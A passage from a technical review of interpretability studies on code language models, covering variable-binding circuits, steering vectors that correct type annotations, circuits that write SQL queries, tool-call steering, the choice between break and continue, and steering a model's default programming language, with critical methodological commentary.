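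Patching heads one at a time showed which ones move the information. L6H5 and, to a lesser extent, L7H7 handle the first hop. L7H2, L8H3 and L9H4 contribute most to the second and third, and three heads in layer 11 move the number to the colon. L8H3 takes part in two hops, so the model probably stores the result of each hop in a similar form.

To retrieve the 2 for `k` in the third line, the model needs some record at the position of the 2 that the program assigned it to `k`. The researchers looked for this record in the residual stream at the token to the right of each equals sign. They trained one linear classifier to predict the number there using only 10 components, and another to predict the variable on the left of the equals sign using only 26. They then replaced only those components with their values from a program with a different number or name. The intervention succeeded in 92.17%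 of cases for numbers and 87.08% for names.

The model therefore stores the name at the value token, as in the account of the sparse model, and changing the stored name changes what the model retrieves. Training also covered every letter, so the mechanism can't be specific to one name. In a separate run, Wu and colleagues left 10% of the letter-number combinations out of training, and the model learned to handle them just as well.

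### Where the shortcuts remain

The finished model still uses the first-line shortcut. When the answer is on the first line and the chain has at least two hops, the model copies the number directly to the colon in an early layer instead of passing it along the chain. Throughout training, patching the colon at layer 2 changed the answer in more than 80% of programs with the answer on the first line. The second-line shortcut mattered only early in training.

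The model's shortcut works only near the program length it trained on, so the model can fail even on very short programs. On programs of 2 to 25 lines, it stayed accurate when the answer was on the second line or later. When the answer was on the first line, accuracy dropped sharply in programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17.

Longer chains are less well understood. In programs with four hops, patching traced the number only as far as the second token in the chain, although the model answers these programs correctly. The model may carry the number along several routes at once, so changing one of them would have little effect.

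The model also stayed accurate on chains of up to 13 hops, provided that the answer was not on the first two lines. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence of a systematic mechanism. But the heads they identified handle roughly one hop per layer, which isn't enough for 13 hops in a 12-layer model. The model may sometimes resolve several hops in one layer. The test may also be easier than it looks, because if the programs kept their usual length, a 13-hop chain would leave only three other assignments, and so few wrong numbers to choose from.

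Another experiment tested whether the model keeps a running table of every variable's value, as a Python interpreter does. Linear probes (simple classifiers) at the end of each line recovered the value of an assigned variable at most 31% of the time, and the whole table about 9% of the time. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model tracks only the assignments it needs. This can't be quite right for the lines before the query, because the model can attend only to earlier text and so processes those lines without any information about which variable the query will name. A better reading is that the model works out values for many variables but leaves each one at its own line, where a probe at the end of another line would miss it.

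Larger models trained on ordinary text may link names and values differently. Wu and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Davies and colleagues traced how LLaMA-13B retrieves variables in arithmetic problems to nine attention heads and one MLP. They also describe Feng and Steinhardt's finding that sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA models attach a shared "binding ID" vector to an entity and its attribute. Later work tied this kind of link to the order of the pairs. A model that uses binding IDs could match `current` to its type without copying the name to the value token.

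### Correcting a wrong type annotation

The programs above state each variable's value outright. A function's argument often has no visible value, so its type depends on how the function uses it:

```
def is_long(s):
    return len(s.strip()) > 80
```

Here `s` should be a string, because the code calls `.strip()` on it. In Python and TypeScript (a typed version of JavaScript), programmers can write such types as annotations or leave them out. *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering* (Lucchetti and Guha, 2025) studies why models sometimes fill in the wrong type. For models trained to fill gaps in code, the prompt contains the text before the annotation, then the text after it, and then a marker, after which the model generates the annotation.

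The researchers started with real code from GitHub in which the model predicted an annotation correctly. They then made random edits that leave the correct type unchanged:

- renaming a function argument everywhere it appears
- deleting a different annotation
- renaming a class or other type defined in the program
- giving a built-in type a new name

They kept editing until the model made a mistake. In one 70-line Python file, renaming `config` to `__tmp0` was enough to change the prediction from `dict` to `Repository`. The original and edited versions form a pair, and the steering vector for layer ℓ is

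*v*ℓ = average of (activation on the original − activation on the edited version)

The researchers take activations from the last token before the annotation and average over hundreds of pairs. To steer a prediction on new code, they add the vector at the same position, usually in five neighbouring layers.

The experiments covered five models with one to seven billion parameters, including CodeLlama. Each test set had 100 edited prompts that the model got wrong, so accuracy before steering was zero. On TypeScript with every kind of edit, steering in the middle or later layers corrected 50% to 60% of predictions, depending on the model. When the edits only renamed types, it corrected up to 80%. Adding worked examples to the prompt had a negligible effect on problems that steering could solve. Steering did not make vague predictions more precise, such as `any`, which allows every type.

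The 2024 version of the study gives more detail on StarCoderBase-1B, the smallest of the five. Lucchetti and Guha compared vectors made from the same language, vectors made from the other language, and a random vector. The table shows the percentage of wrong predictions each corrected.

| Edits | Python: same language | Python: other language | Python: random | TypeScript: same language | TypeScript: other language | TypeScript: random |
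|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename types | 90 | 85 | 10 | 75 | 77 | 11 |
| Remove annotations | 48 | 38 | 20 | 41 | 36 | 31 |
| Rename variables | 24 | 24 | 17 | 29 | 20 | 26 |
| All edits | 36 | 27 | 16 | 51 | 34 | 11 |

For renamed types, a vector made from one language works almost as well on the other language as a vector made from that language. Lucchetti and Guha conclude that the model uses a shared mechanism to predict types in both languages, and they repeat this conclusion in the 2025 version.

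The evidence is weaker for the other edits. With all edits combined, vectors made from the other language keep a little over half of the benefit after subtracting the random vector's score. For renamed variables in TypeScript, the Python vector did worse than a random one, and even the TypeScript vector did only three percentage points better than random, or about 16 of 539 prompts. This is an important gap in the evidence because renaming variables is the most direct test of whether a model relies on names rather than how the code uses them. StarCoderBase-7B did better here, with 26% against 9% for a random vector.

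### Why a working vector does not reveal the mechanism

Lucchetti and Guha consider two explanations for the errors, that the model never learned a reliable way to predict types, or that it did and the edits stop that mechanism from activating. They favour the second, and one part of their evidence supports it well. The same vector corrects many different types, and the test sets limit how often each type appears. A fixed vector can't contain the right answer for every prompt, so the model must still get the particular type from somewhere else.

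The vector may work by lowering the logits of artificial names rather than by switching on a separate mechanism for types. Suppose that after an edit, the model gives the artificial name `Type0` a logit of 3.0 and the correct type, `float`, a logit of 2.5. A vector that lowers artificial names by 1 would make `float` the top prediction without changing how the model works out types. Lowering the new names would rarely do harm, because the edits leave the correct type unchanged. This would also explain why steering works best on renamed types and, if the edits used similar names in both languages, why it carries over from one to the other. Projecting the vectors onto the vocabulary would show whether they lower such names.

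The vectors may also mix several effects. In the 2024 version, the two prompts in a pair differed by an average edit distance (roughly, the number of changed characters) of 74 in Python and 327 in TypeScript. The original files were probably in most of the models' training data, but the edited ones almost certainly were not. Part of the average difference may therefore represent whether the code was familiar, and the models may have made some of their correct predictions on the originals from memory.

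The researchers also fine-tuned StarCoderBase-1B, which means they trained it further on the task, using Python code with renamed types. This gave about the same accuracy as steering, which they took as a further sign that steering acts on the part of the model responsible for types. But the two methods may reach similar accuracy in different ways, since fine-tuning can change every weight and steering changes none.

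The same method of making vectors also works when there is no hidden right answer to recover. Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026) used it in *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control* to shift which programming language or library three code models chose, often even when the prompt asked for the opposite.

Researchers could test whether the model normally relies on the steering direction by removing it from the activations on unedited code. If the model still predicted correctly, it would not need the direction. If its predictions failed, researchers could begin to trace a circuit by patching individual heads to see which ones write to the direction and which read from it.

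The three studies would therefore help to different degrees when a model makes mistakes after someone renames `current` to `__tmp0`. In the sparse model, a researcher could check whether head 73 still copies the new name and whether head 26 still matches it. In the model that Wu and colleagues trained, patching could locate the hop where the value is lost, although the account of long chains has gaps. In StarCoderBase, a vector might correct the prediction, but researchers could not tell which head had failed. Of the three models, only StarCoderBase was trained on a broad range of real code.

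## Writing SQL queries

The circuits described so far each choose a single token. A database query has many tokens, and one wrong token can make the query invalid or cause it to return the wrong data. *TinySQL* (Harrasse, Quirke and colleagues, 2025) investigates which components small models use to write whole queries in SQL, the standard language for retrieving data from a database.

The model receives a request in English and a table definition, and has to write the matching query. In the following example, modelled on the paper's dataset, the request is "show me earnings and city from staff, highest earnings first". The first line of code is the table definition and the second is the correct query.

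```
CREATE TABLE employees (city TEXT, salary INT, birthday DATE)

SELECT salary, city FROM employees ORDER BY salary DESC
```

| Part of the query | What determines it |
|---|---|
| `SELECT` | Grammar, since every query in the dataset starts this way |
| `salary` (both times) | The request for the meaning ("earnings"), the table definition for the spelling |
| `,` | The request, which asks for another column |
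| `city` | The request, which uses the column's exact name |
| `FROM` | Grammar, but the request determines when the list of columns ends |
| `employees` | The table definition, which names only one table |
| `ORDER` | The request |
| `BY` | Grammar, since it must follow `ORDER` |
| `DESC` | The request ("highest earnings first") |

Only `SELECT` and `BY` follow from grammar alone. The model can copy `employees` without using the request's meaning, but to write `salary` it has to link "earnings" to the right column and then copy its name.

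### Levels of difficulty

The dataset has five levels. Level 1 queries only select columns from one table. Level 2 adds sorting with `ORDER BY`, level 3 adds functions such as `COUNT` and `MIN`, level 4 adds filters with `WHERE`, and level 5 adds a second table with `JOIN`. In the basic versions, requests use the exact names from the table definition. The synonym versions replace 80% of table names and half of the column names. A script generated 100,000 examples for each version of each level, using 50 sentence templates for the requests.

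Harrasse and colleagues fine-tuned three existing models on this data. The smallest, TinyStories-33M, has two layers and originally learned to write children's stories. The table shows the percentage of queries that exactly matched the correct answer, first for exact names and then for synonyms.

| Model | Layers | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 2 | 98.8 / 93.0 | 97.6 / 92.0 | 94.3 / 85.6 |
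| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24 | 100 / 99.5 | 100 / 99.6 | 99.8 / 98.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 100 / 99.7 | 100 / 99.6 | 99.9 / 99.4 |

The researchers trained only TinyStories on levels 4 and 5, and list no accuracies for those versions.

High scores here show that a model has learned the templates, which don't always follow normal SQL usage. In one level 5 example, the request ends with "grouped by rating", but the correct answer puts `rating` in the `ORDER BY` clause instead of `GROUP BY`, the SQL clause for grouping.

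### Shortcuts in the training data

The researchers tested where TinyStories gets its names by putting one name in the request and a different one in the table definition. After training on the basic version of level 1, the model took table names from the definition and column names from the request. This works whenever the two sources agree, so the model could succeed without learning to match a request to a column. The researchers created the synonym versions to remove this shortcut, and used models trained on them for the rest of the study.

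According to the first version of the study, from March 2025, the researchers had found another shortcut in an early draft of the dataset. Its queries had line breaks, which made them easier for people to read, but the models came to rely on the line breaks when processing column names and did poorly on queries with a different layout. They removed the line breaks from the dataset.

### Circuits from edge attribution patching

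To find circuits, Harrasse and colleagues changed one part of the input at a time, such as the table name in the request, a column name in the definition or the word for the sort direction. For each part, they made 15 batches of 100 prompt pairs. They used edge attribution patching (EAP) to find the ten most important connections in each batch, then kept those that appeared in every batch, or in 80% of batches at level 3.

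They then collected the attention heads on these connections, set the output of all other heads to zero and measured the resulting accuracy. All the models in the table below had been trained on synonym versions.

| Model | Trained → tested | Attention kept | Accuracy | Random sets of similar size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | Level 1 → 1 | 14 of 32 heads | 85.4% | 54.6% |
| TinyStories | Level 3 → 1 | 19 of 32 heads | 97.6% | 82.8% |
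| TinyStories | Level 3 → 2 | 16 of 32 heads | 74.6% | 57.8% |
| TinyStories | Level 3 → 3 | 18 of 32 heads | 78.3% | 66.7% |
| Qwen | Level 1 → 1 | 14 of 24 layers | 71.6% | 30.0% |
| Llama | Level 1 → 1 | 14 of 16 layers | 82% | not reported |

The circuits beat random sets by 12 to 42 percentage points, so EAP finds heads that matter. But the circuits are large, and in TinyStories, keeping a random half of the heads preserves much of the accuracy. The test also can't show which heads supply a table name and which affect the sorting, because the researchers pooled heads from every part of the input. An accuracy score for the whole query doesn't show whether the remaining mistakes are in keywords or in names.

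EAP worked less well on the larger models. Their most important connections often ran between MLPs, so EAP selected few heads, and keeping only those recovered just 5–10% accuracy. The researchers instead kept all the heads in any layer where EAP had selected at least one. For Llama, this left out only two layers, so it hardly narrows down where the computation happens.

### Heads that handle names

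SAEs gave more specific results for TinyStories. The researchers found the SAE features that were most active on each kind of name, converted them back into attention head outputs, and listed the four heads with the largest outputs in each layer.

On requests with exact names, the lists were the same for table names, column names and the columns in `ORDER BY` clauses. In layer 0, they contained heads 1, 8, 10 and 14 for the models trained on levels 2 and 3. In layer 1, they contained heads 1, 4, 8 and 13 for the level 2 model and heads 1, 2, 6 and 13 for the level 3 model.

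Harrasse and colleagues suggest that the model may use one mechanism to select any part of the prompt for copying, or that each head may have several functions. These heads may instead produce large outputs on almost every token, and a large output doesn't show that later components use it. A similar list for a keyword such as `FROM` would help tell these explanations apart. The study doesn't identify a head that decides whether to write `ORDER BY`.

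The researchers also used SAEs to build complete circuits. They selected the smallest set of features that nearly reproduced the model's output, traced those features to heads and MLP neurons, and set everything else to zero. For TinyStories, these circuits were 80.6% to 87.7% accurate on levels 1 to 4 and 70% accurate on level 5. They kept 9 to 11 of the 16 heads in layer 0 and, in most cases, every MLP neuron in that layer.

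Heads 1, 3, 8, 10 and 13 in layer 0 appear in all six circuits, from the simplest level to the hardest. The researchers fine-tuned every version from the same copy of TinyStories, so the overlap may come from functions that the heads already had. They report no repeats with other random seeds, although changing the seed greatly changed attention patterns in the small bracket models that Wen and colleagues trained.

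The size of the SAE circuits is uncertain because two tables list different figures. For the model trained on level 3 and tested on level 1, the circuit includes 38% of the model's components in one table and 22.5% in the other. For Qwen, the figures are 70% and 61%. When the researchers counted only attention heads, a circuit for Qwen needed about 3% of them, so most of its size comes from MLPs.

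### Disagreements between methods

Harrasse and colleagues compared the heads chosen by EAP and SAEs, and concluded that EAP's heads overlapped more with the SAE circuits than with random ones. But in their figures for the model trained on level 3 and tested on level 1, the overlap in layer 0 was 70% for the SAE circuit and about 75% for random circuits.

Large circuits also overlap by chance. A circuit of 10 heads chosen at random from 16 will contain, on average, 62.5% of any other set of those heads. The table below uses the study's lists of heads for layer 0. The last column shows how many shared heads we would expect if the methods had chosen heads independently.

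| Trained → tested | Heads from EAP | Heads from SAEs | Shared | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 → 1 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 4.5 |
| Level 3 → 1 | 12 | 10 | 7 | 7.5 |
| Level 3 → 2 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 5.6 |
| Level 3 → 3 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 6.3 |

The two methods clearly agree only on the level 1 model. In two of the other three cases, they shared fewer heads than expected by chance. The overlap is therefore weak evidence that both methods found the same mechanism.

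Activation patching gave even less stable results. The researchers used only three-column tables and compared prompts of the same type, such as requests for only the first column, but the important heads still differed considerably between prompts. This was partly why the researchers turned to EAP and SAEs, which both combine results from many prompts. Combining them makes the findings more stable but may merge several circuits that the model uses on different prompts.

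Mean ablation produced much smaller circuits than zero ablation, but Harrasse and colleagues left them out of their main results because random sets of the same size did about as well. One likely reason is that the queries share keywords and layout. Averaging a head's output over them preserves this shared information, so replacing the output with the average may remove little that the model needs.

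They also acknowledge that even their best circuits recover only part of the accuracy, which suggests that important mechanisms are missing from the circuits. They did not run EAP on levels 4 and 5 because it needed too much computation and gave diminishing returns on harder tasks.

### Keywords and names in later layers

The researchers used the logit lens to find at which of Qwen's 24 layers each token becomes the top prediction. They describe two phases, in which the model first predicts SQL keywords and then fills in names from the database table. In one query, `COUNT` became the top prediction at layer 16, while the table name `orders` still ranked 166th at layer 23 and became the top prediction only at layer 24. The table in this section shows three queries in detail.

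| Token | Query with `COUNT` | Query with `MIN` | Query with `ORDER BY` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `COUNT` or `MIN` | about 17 | 21 | – |
| `FROM` | 21 | 21 | 22 |
| `AS` | 24 | 24 | – |
| Table name | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Column name | 24 | 24 | 24 |

Names come last, but the keywords become the top prediction at different layers. `AS` is the easiest to predict, because in this dataset it always follows a function such as `COUNT(amount)`, yet it becomes the top prediction only at the final layer. `COUNT`, which depends on the request, does so much earlier. The order therefore doesn't match a simple division between grammar and meaning.

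After layer 1, `COUNT` already ranked 392nd in the vocabulary, while `orders` ranked 43,497th. A keyword may rank high simply because it appears in many queries. The model may also select a name before the logit lens can detect it.

*On Linearizing Structured Data in Encoder-Decoder Language Models* (2024) looked more directly at how a model chooses columns. It studied an older type of model, in which an encoder reads the whole input before a separate decoder writes the query. For columns the query needed, one encoder head attended strongly to the English request and little to the rest of the table. Two other heads attended strongly to a particular token at the start of the input for columns the query didn't need. These patterns suggest that the encoder has already identified the relevant columns, but they don't show whether the decoder relies on those heads.

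### Tool calls and JSON

Language models also write structured text when they call tools, such as a weather service or a calculator. A call names the tool and gives its arguments, often in JSON, a format that stores names and values inside braces and quotation marks.

*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) used activation patching to locate the choice between calling a tool and replying in text. The prompts came in pairs that differed in the verb, one asking for an action and the other only for analysis. Copying the residual stream from the action prompt into the analysis prompt could make the model start a tool call. This worked at the verb in earlier layers and at the last position of the prompt in later layers. At layer 24, patching the last position produced a tool call on every analysis prompt in the test set.

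Which tool the model names is a separate choice. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) patched individual heads and MLP layers in two 4-billion-parameter models and found a few that contribute to this choice. They also steered eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters by adding the difference between the average activations for two tools, which switched the call to the intended tool in 56–78% of pairs.

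Part of the choice of tool happens before the model scores the tool's name. In the middle layers of the three models examined closely, the original steering direction switched more calls than a direction built only to raise that score. The comparison was needed because steering the last layer could have worked simply by raising the score.

Steering at the last layer changes only the first token of the answer, which is not enough when two tool names start with the same token. Four of the tools had names that began with `get`, and a model steered from `get_weather` to `get_news` wrote `get` and then completed the original name. After a successful switch, some models also adapted the arguments to the new tool, for example by changing `"input": "Tokyo"` to `"query": "weather in Tokyo"`. Supplying the new name without steering had a similar effect, so the arguments may follow from the name already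 written.

The prompt in these steering experiments already contained the opening brace and the label for the tool's name, so the experiments don't show how a model produces the format itself. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used interventions to trace the components that write JSON's braces, quotation marks and commas.

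## Choosing a loop keyword and a programming language

Harrasse and colleagues found large circuits for whole SQL queries, but no head that determines whether a query gets an `ORDER BY` clause. Python's loop keywords offer a simpler version of the problem. `break` ends a loop, while `continue` skips the rest of the current pass and starts the next one. Python allows both in the same places, so the choice depends on the purpose of the loop:

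```
# stop at any negative number
for n in numbers:
    if n < 0:
```

The next keyword should be `break`. If the comment were `# skip any negative number`, it should be `continue`.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Loop Control-Flow Generation*, a 2026 study, examines how Gemma-2 2B, a small general-purpose model from Google, chooses a loop keyword. The researchers used direct logit attribution to rank attention heads by their contribution to the prediction. They then patched the top five heads together, using 100 randomly paired prompts.

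For `break`, the five heads recovered 25.4% of the gap in logit difference between the clean and corrupted prompts (95% confidence interval 15.3% to 34.1%). They carry some of the relevant information, but other parts of the model must carry most of it. For `continue`, the recovery from the same procedure was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The logit difference changed slightly, mainly because the logit of `break` changed.

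Suppose `continue` has a logit of 8 and `break` a logit of 6, and the difference between these logits changes by 4 from one prompt to the other. An intervention that raises the logit of `break` to 6.2 closes 5% of that gap without changing the logit of `continue`. Intervening on heads that select `continue` should have changed that logit.

### Heads that matter without choosing the keyword

A head can rank high in direct logit attribution and still have little to do with the choice of keyword. If a head adds 1.0 to the `continue` logit in every loop, whatever the loop is for, it will rank near the top. But patching will replace its output with an almost identical one, so the prediction will barely change.

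A head may also raise both keywords together. Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of SAE features, lists a feature in layer 23 of Gemma-2 2B that raises `continue` by 1.32 and `break` by 0.87 per unit of activation. This raises both keywords relative to words such as `print`, but favours `continue` over `break` by only 0.45. A feature in layer 0, which Neuronpedia labels as responding to control flow statements, separates the two by 0.05. The layer 0 feature's other top tokens are mostly unrelated fragments, so its projection onto the vocabulary is a poor guide to its function. Nobody has linked either feature to the heads in the loop study.

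Direct logit attribution also does not measure what a head does through other heads. In GPT-2 small, *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) identified three heads that help the model name the right person by changing the keys of later heads. Two more heads had opposite effects depending on whether they acted through those later heads' keys or their values. A ranking by direct contribution can also include a head even though later layers cancel its output.

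The loop study concludes that the two keywords rely on qualitatively different mechanisms. The result for `continue` is weak evidence for this, because the ranking may have picked the wrong five heads. One mechanism could also produce both results. If `continue` is Gemma's default and the model makes `break` more or less likely depending on the loop, the top heads for `continue` would be those that supply the default, and patching them would have almost no effect. Patching the five `break` heads on the `continue` prompts would test this explanation.

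The prompt pairs matter too, because random pairing probably makes the two loops differ in more than the reason for choosing a keyword. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* compared two ways of corrupting a prompt on the task of choosing a later year. One swapped a token, and the other added random noise to the token's embedding. The two methods identified mostly different heads in the same model.

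Neurons might separate the keywords better than heads do. *What, Where, and How* (2026) examines neurons associated with loop control and other programming concepts in a Qwen and a DeepSeek model, using Python and Rust. Its ablation test checks whether removing a concept's neurons lowers the probability of the target token more on prompts about that concept than on matched prompts, and more than removing the same number of random neurons does. The researchers report that the results support their account, but they ran this test only for Qwen on Python, which they chose because its pattern across layers was clearest.

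### Measuring the preference for Python

A model also has to choose a programming language, and code models usually write Python when the prompt doesn't name one. In *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026) investigated whether a small group of components produces this default and whether editing a few components could redirect the choice. They don't treat the default as a bug, because the model has to pick some language, and they think the most likely cause is the large share of Python in training data.

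The study tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of CodeLlama-7B, DeepSeek-Coder at 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-Coder at 7 and 14 billion. The instruction-tuned versions have had further training to follow requests. The target languages were Rust, C# and PHP.

The main prompts were 64 pairs built from four simple functions, such as adding two numbers or greeting someone. This is the Python member of one pair:

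```
# language: python
def add(a, b):
    return a + b
# language: python
```

The other member has the same function in the target language, with tags such as `// language: rust`. After the second tag, the model has to start a new function, so its next token reveals the language. Kumar and colleagues measured

preference = total probability of target-language tokens − total probability of Python tokens

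For Rust, the tokens are `fn`, `mut` and `::`, and for Python they are `def`, `self` and `:`. A score near +1 means the model is about to write the target language, and a score near −1 means it is about to write Python. The main summary figure, separation, is the score on the target-language prompt minus the score on the Python prompt. For CodeLlama and Rust, it is 0.818 − (−0.693) = 1.511.

The lists for C# and PHP correspond to twice as many tokens as the list for Rust, which could raise their scores. The effect seems small, since separation averaged 1.60 for Rust, 1.65 for C# and 1.66 for PHP in the base models.

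Because the measure uses probabilities, it can also hide a substantial effect on the logits. If `def` has a probability of 90% and `fn` has 0.1%, adding 2 to the logit of `fn` changes the preference by only about 0.01.

### Tags, bare requests and natural code

Separation was larger in the bigger model of each family. It was also larger in the instruction-tuned version than in the base version in all 15 comparisons, by 12% on average. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the preference grows with size and survives instruction tuning. But each of these prompts names its language in a tag, so a model with no default language would still get a high separation if it followed tags perfectly. The increases may only mean that larger and instruction-tuned models follow tags more reliably.

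A better test of the default used ten plain requests with no tag, such as "Write a function that adds two numbers." The base models leaned towards Python in 12 of 15 combinations of model and target language. The three exceptions were all for PHP, possibly because the PHP list includes `function`, an ordinary English word that might appear in a reply to such a request.

Kumar and colleagues describe the untagged preference as one to two orders of magnitude smaller than separation, which fits CodeLlama but not Qwen. CodeLlama scored −0.010 against Rust, less than 1% of its separation, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored −0.387, or 23% of its separation. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored −0.250, so this measure does not support the claim that the preference grows with model size.

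The researchers also repeated the measurement on 128 pairs of naturally occurring functions from XLCoST, a collection of equivalent programs in several languages. Separation was below 0.012 in all ten settings, which covered C# and PHP in the five base models, compared with about 1.6 on the tagged prompts. They scored each pair at the point where its functions ended, and a language-defining keyword rarely comes next there. Both totals in the formula were therefore close to zero, so the low separation doesn't show that the models lose their preference on natural code.

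### Searching for a circuit

Kumar and colleagues used the same search in every setting:

1. Mean-ablate each attention head and each MLP on the target-language prompt, and rank them by how much the preference for the target language drops.
2. Keep the top 12 or the top 40 as candidates. This number is the search budget.
3. Copy each candidate's activation from the target-language run into the Python run and measure how far the preference shifts.
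4. Add candidates in order of their individual shifts until the total reaches 90% of the shift from patching all the candidates together. These components form the circuit.
5. Compare the circuit's shift with those of 30 random sets containing the same number of components.

The comparison uses Welch's t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain. With 15 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, at least one false positive would appear more than half the time, so the researchers applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. If only one of 15 circuits passes, its uncorrected p-value must be no higher than about 0.0033. The researchers called a circuit specific if it passed the corrected test and shifted the preference towards the target language.

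The table covers all 55 settings. Patching counts as a success if it turns a negative preference positive on the Python prompt. Steering counts as a success if the most likely next token becomes one from the target language.

| Prompts and models | Budget | Settings | Specific circuits | Patching succeeds | Steering succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged, base | 12 | 15 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tagged, base | 40 | 15 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
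| Tagged, instruction-tuned | 12 | 15 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Natural code, base | 12 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An earlier version of the study included only the first row, and concluded that the preference could rarely be localized and never steered.

### Twelve components or forty

Raising the budget from 12 to 40 increased the number of specific circuits from one to six, but most of the six have very little effect. The table compares each circuit's shift with the separation, the full gap between the Python and target-language prompts in the same setting.

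| Model | Target | Shift, budget 12 | Shift, budget 40 | Share of the gap, budget 40 | Components, budget 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | Rust | +0.066 | +0.066 | 4% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | C# | −0.019 | +0.612 | 41% | 39 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | C# | +0.005 | +0.023 | 1% | 2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | PHP | −0.006 | +0.049 | 3% | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | PHP | −0.011 | +1.250 | 71% | 4 |
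| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | C# | −0.030 | +0.018 | 1% | 1 |

Only the Qwen circuit for PHP is both small and powerful. It consists of the MLPs in layers 22, 23 and 24 and one attention head, L27H13. The DeepSeek circuit for C# closes 41% of the gap but includes 39 of the 40 candidates.

A larger budget can help even when the final circuit is small. The four Qwen components would have fitted within a budget of 12, but some probably ranked below twelfth in the first step. That step finds components the model needs on a PHP prompt, while the later steps look for components that can push a Python prompt towards PHP. The two sets can differ because backup components may hide the effect of ablating one of the Qwen MLPs.

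The random comparison is also a weaker test than it sounds. In CodeLlama, about 97% of randomly chosen components would be attention heads, whereas the circuits consist mostly of MLPs. Kumar and colleagues matched the random sets by size but don't mention matching them by type. An MLP could have a larger effect than a random head merely because an MLP layer usually writes more to the residual stream than one head. The 64 prompt pairs also come from only four templates, so treating them as independent would make small shifts look more certain than they are.

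The circuits had no common structure across models. CodeLlama's Rust circuit has only one component, the MLP in layer 9, and the MLPs in other models' circuits range from early to late layers. Kumar and colleagues recommend that researchers test several budgets and report how the result changes, as they already do with random seeds.

### Circuits that push towards Python

Five circuits passed the corrected test but shifted the preference the wrong way. The strongest effect was in CodeLlama, where copying C# activations into a Python prompt strengthened the model's preference for Python. The shift was −0.412 with a budget of 12 and −0.429 with a budget of 40, and the instruction-tuned model gave a similar result.

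Kumar and colleagues attribute this result to the search, not to CodeLlama having components for C# that suppress C#, as a literal reading would suggest. In CodeLlama, patching components in the early layers had little effect, while patching many in the middle and late layers lowered the preference for the target language. The individual shifts of all 40 candidates summed to −0.46 for Rust, −0.43 for C# and −0.46 for PHP, so the damage was similar in every language.

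The search kept different components for different languages. For Rust and PHP, it returned only the MLP in layer 9, leaving out the harmful late components. For C#, it found no smaller set that reached the 90% target, so it returned all 40 components. All five circuits that pointed towards Python came from settings where the search had failed in this way.

A failed search doesn't always produce such a circuit. The study lists the components for 30 settings with tagged prompts (base models with a budget of 40 and instruction-tuned models with a budget of 12). In 13 of them, the search returned every candidate, which is a reason to distrust the circuit's size. Only three of these 13 circuits pushed significantly towards Python. Another, for Rust in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, shifted the preference towards Rust by 1.270, the largest shift in the study.

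The researchers suggest that the damage comes from mismatched context. A late layer's activation in a C# prompt reflects everything the model has read so far, so it may make no sense after a Python tag. They suggest that the model then falls back on its most confident continuation, which after that tag is Python, but this last step is a guess. Damage often spreads probability over more tokens, but here the preference fell from −0.693 to −0.987, so nearly all the probability went to Python tokens. Patching in late activations from an unrelated Python program would help test this explanation. If mismatched context is the cause, those activations should also make the model more confident in Python.

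### Steering harder can undo the effect

To steer a model, Kumar and colleagues took the average difference between each circuit component's activations on the target-language and Python prompts. They multiplied this difference by a strength *α* of 1, 2, 4 or 8 and added the result while the model processed a Python prompt. The table shows the resulting preference for four base models with a budget of 40. Bold marks the strengths at which the most likely next token came from the target language.

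| Model and target | Unsteered | *α* = 1 | *α* = 2 | *α* = 4 | *α* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, PHP | −0.910 | **+0.320** | **+0.824** | **+0.439** | **+0.336** |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, C# | −0.729 | **+0.682** | +0.160 | +0.042 | +0.073 |
| CodeLlama-7B, C# | −0.693 | −0.931 | +0.351 | +0.101 | +0.163 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, Rust | −0.934 | −0.945 | −0.906 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

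In the DeepSeek example, steering works only at the lowest strength. In CodeLlama, the preference becomes positive although the top token is never from C#, because the measure adds up the probabilities of several C# tokens while some other token ranks first. In the last row, the preference rises to zero, but this may not be progress, because zero can mean either that the model is undecided between the two languages or that it is about to write something that belongs to neither list.

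Steering changed the top token in 9 of 45 settings with tagged prompts. Three of these needed a strength of 1, two needed 2, and four needed at least 4. At high strengths the models began to repeat themselves. Kumar and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-Coder-14B towards C# on control prompts that asked for an English–French translation and a Python completion. Its answers contained 126 pieces of C# syntax at a strength of 4 and none at a strength of 2. Steering the same model towards Rust at a strength of 4 made it fail on every prompt that explicitly asked for Rust, though it had handled them all correctly without steering.

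The researchers also looked for the highest safe strength in the two base Qwen models, where "safe" means that all requests for the target language still succeeded and no control prompt produced it. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, this was 8 for Rust, 4 for PHP and 0 for C#. But with a budget of 40, steering that model towards Rust never made a Rust token the most likely one on a Python prompt, even at 8. PHP is the only target for which a safe strength also appears to change the top token in either model.

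In another test, Kumar and colleagues steered CodeLlama towards Rust with 12 components, then repeated the steering with one component left out at a time. The model still identified the language correctly on every prompt, and they concluded that no single component is essential. But the model also scored 100% without any steering, so leaving out a component had little chance of making a difference. Repeating the test on Python prompts where steering succeeds would be more informative, because it would show which omissions make steering fail.

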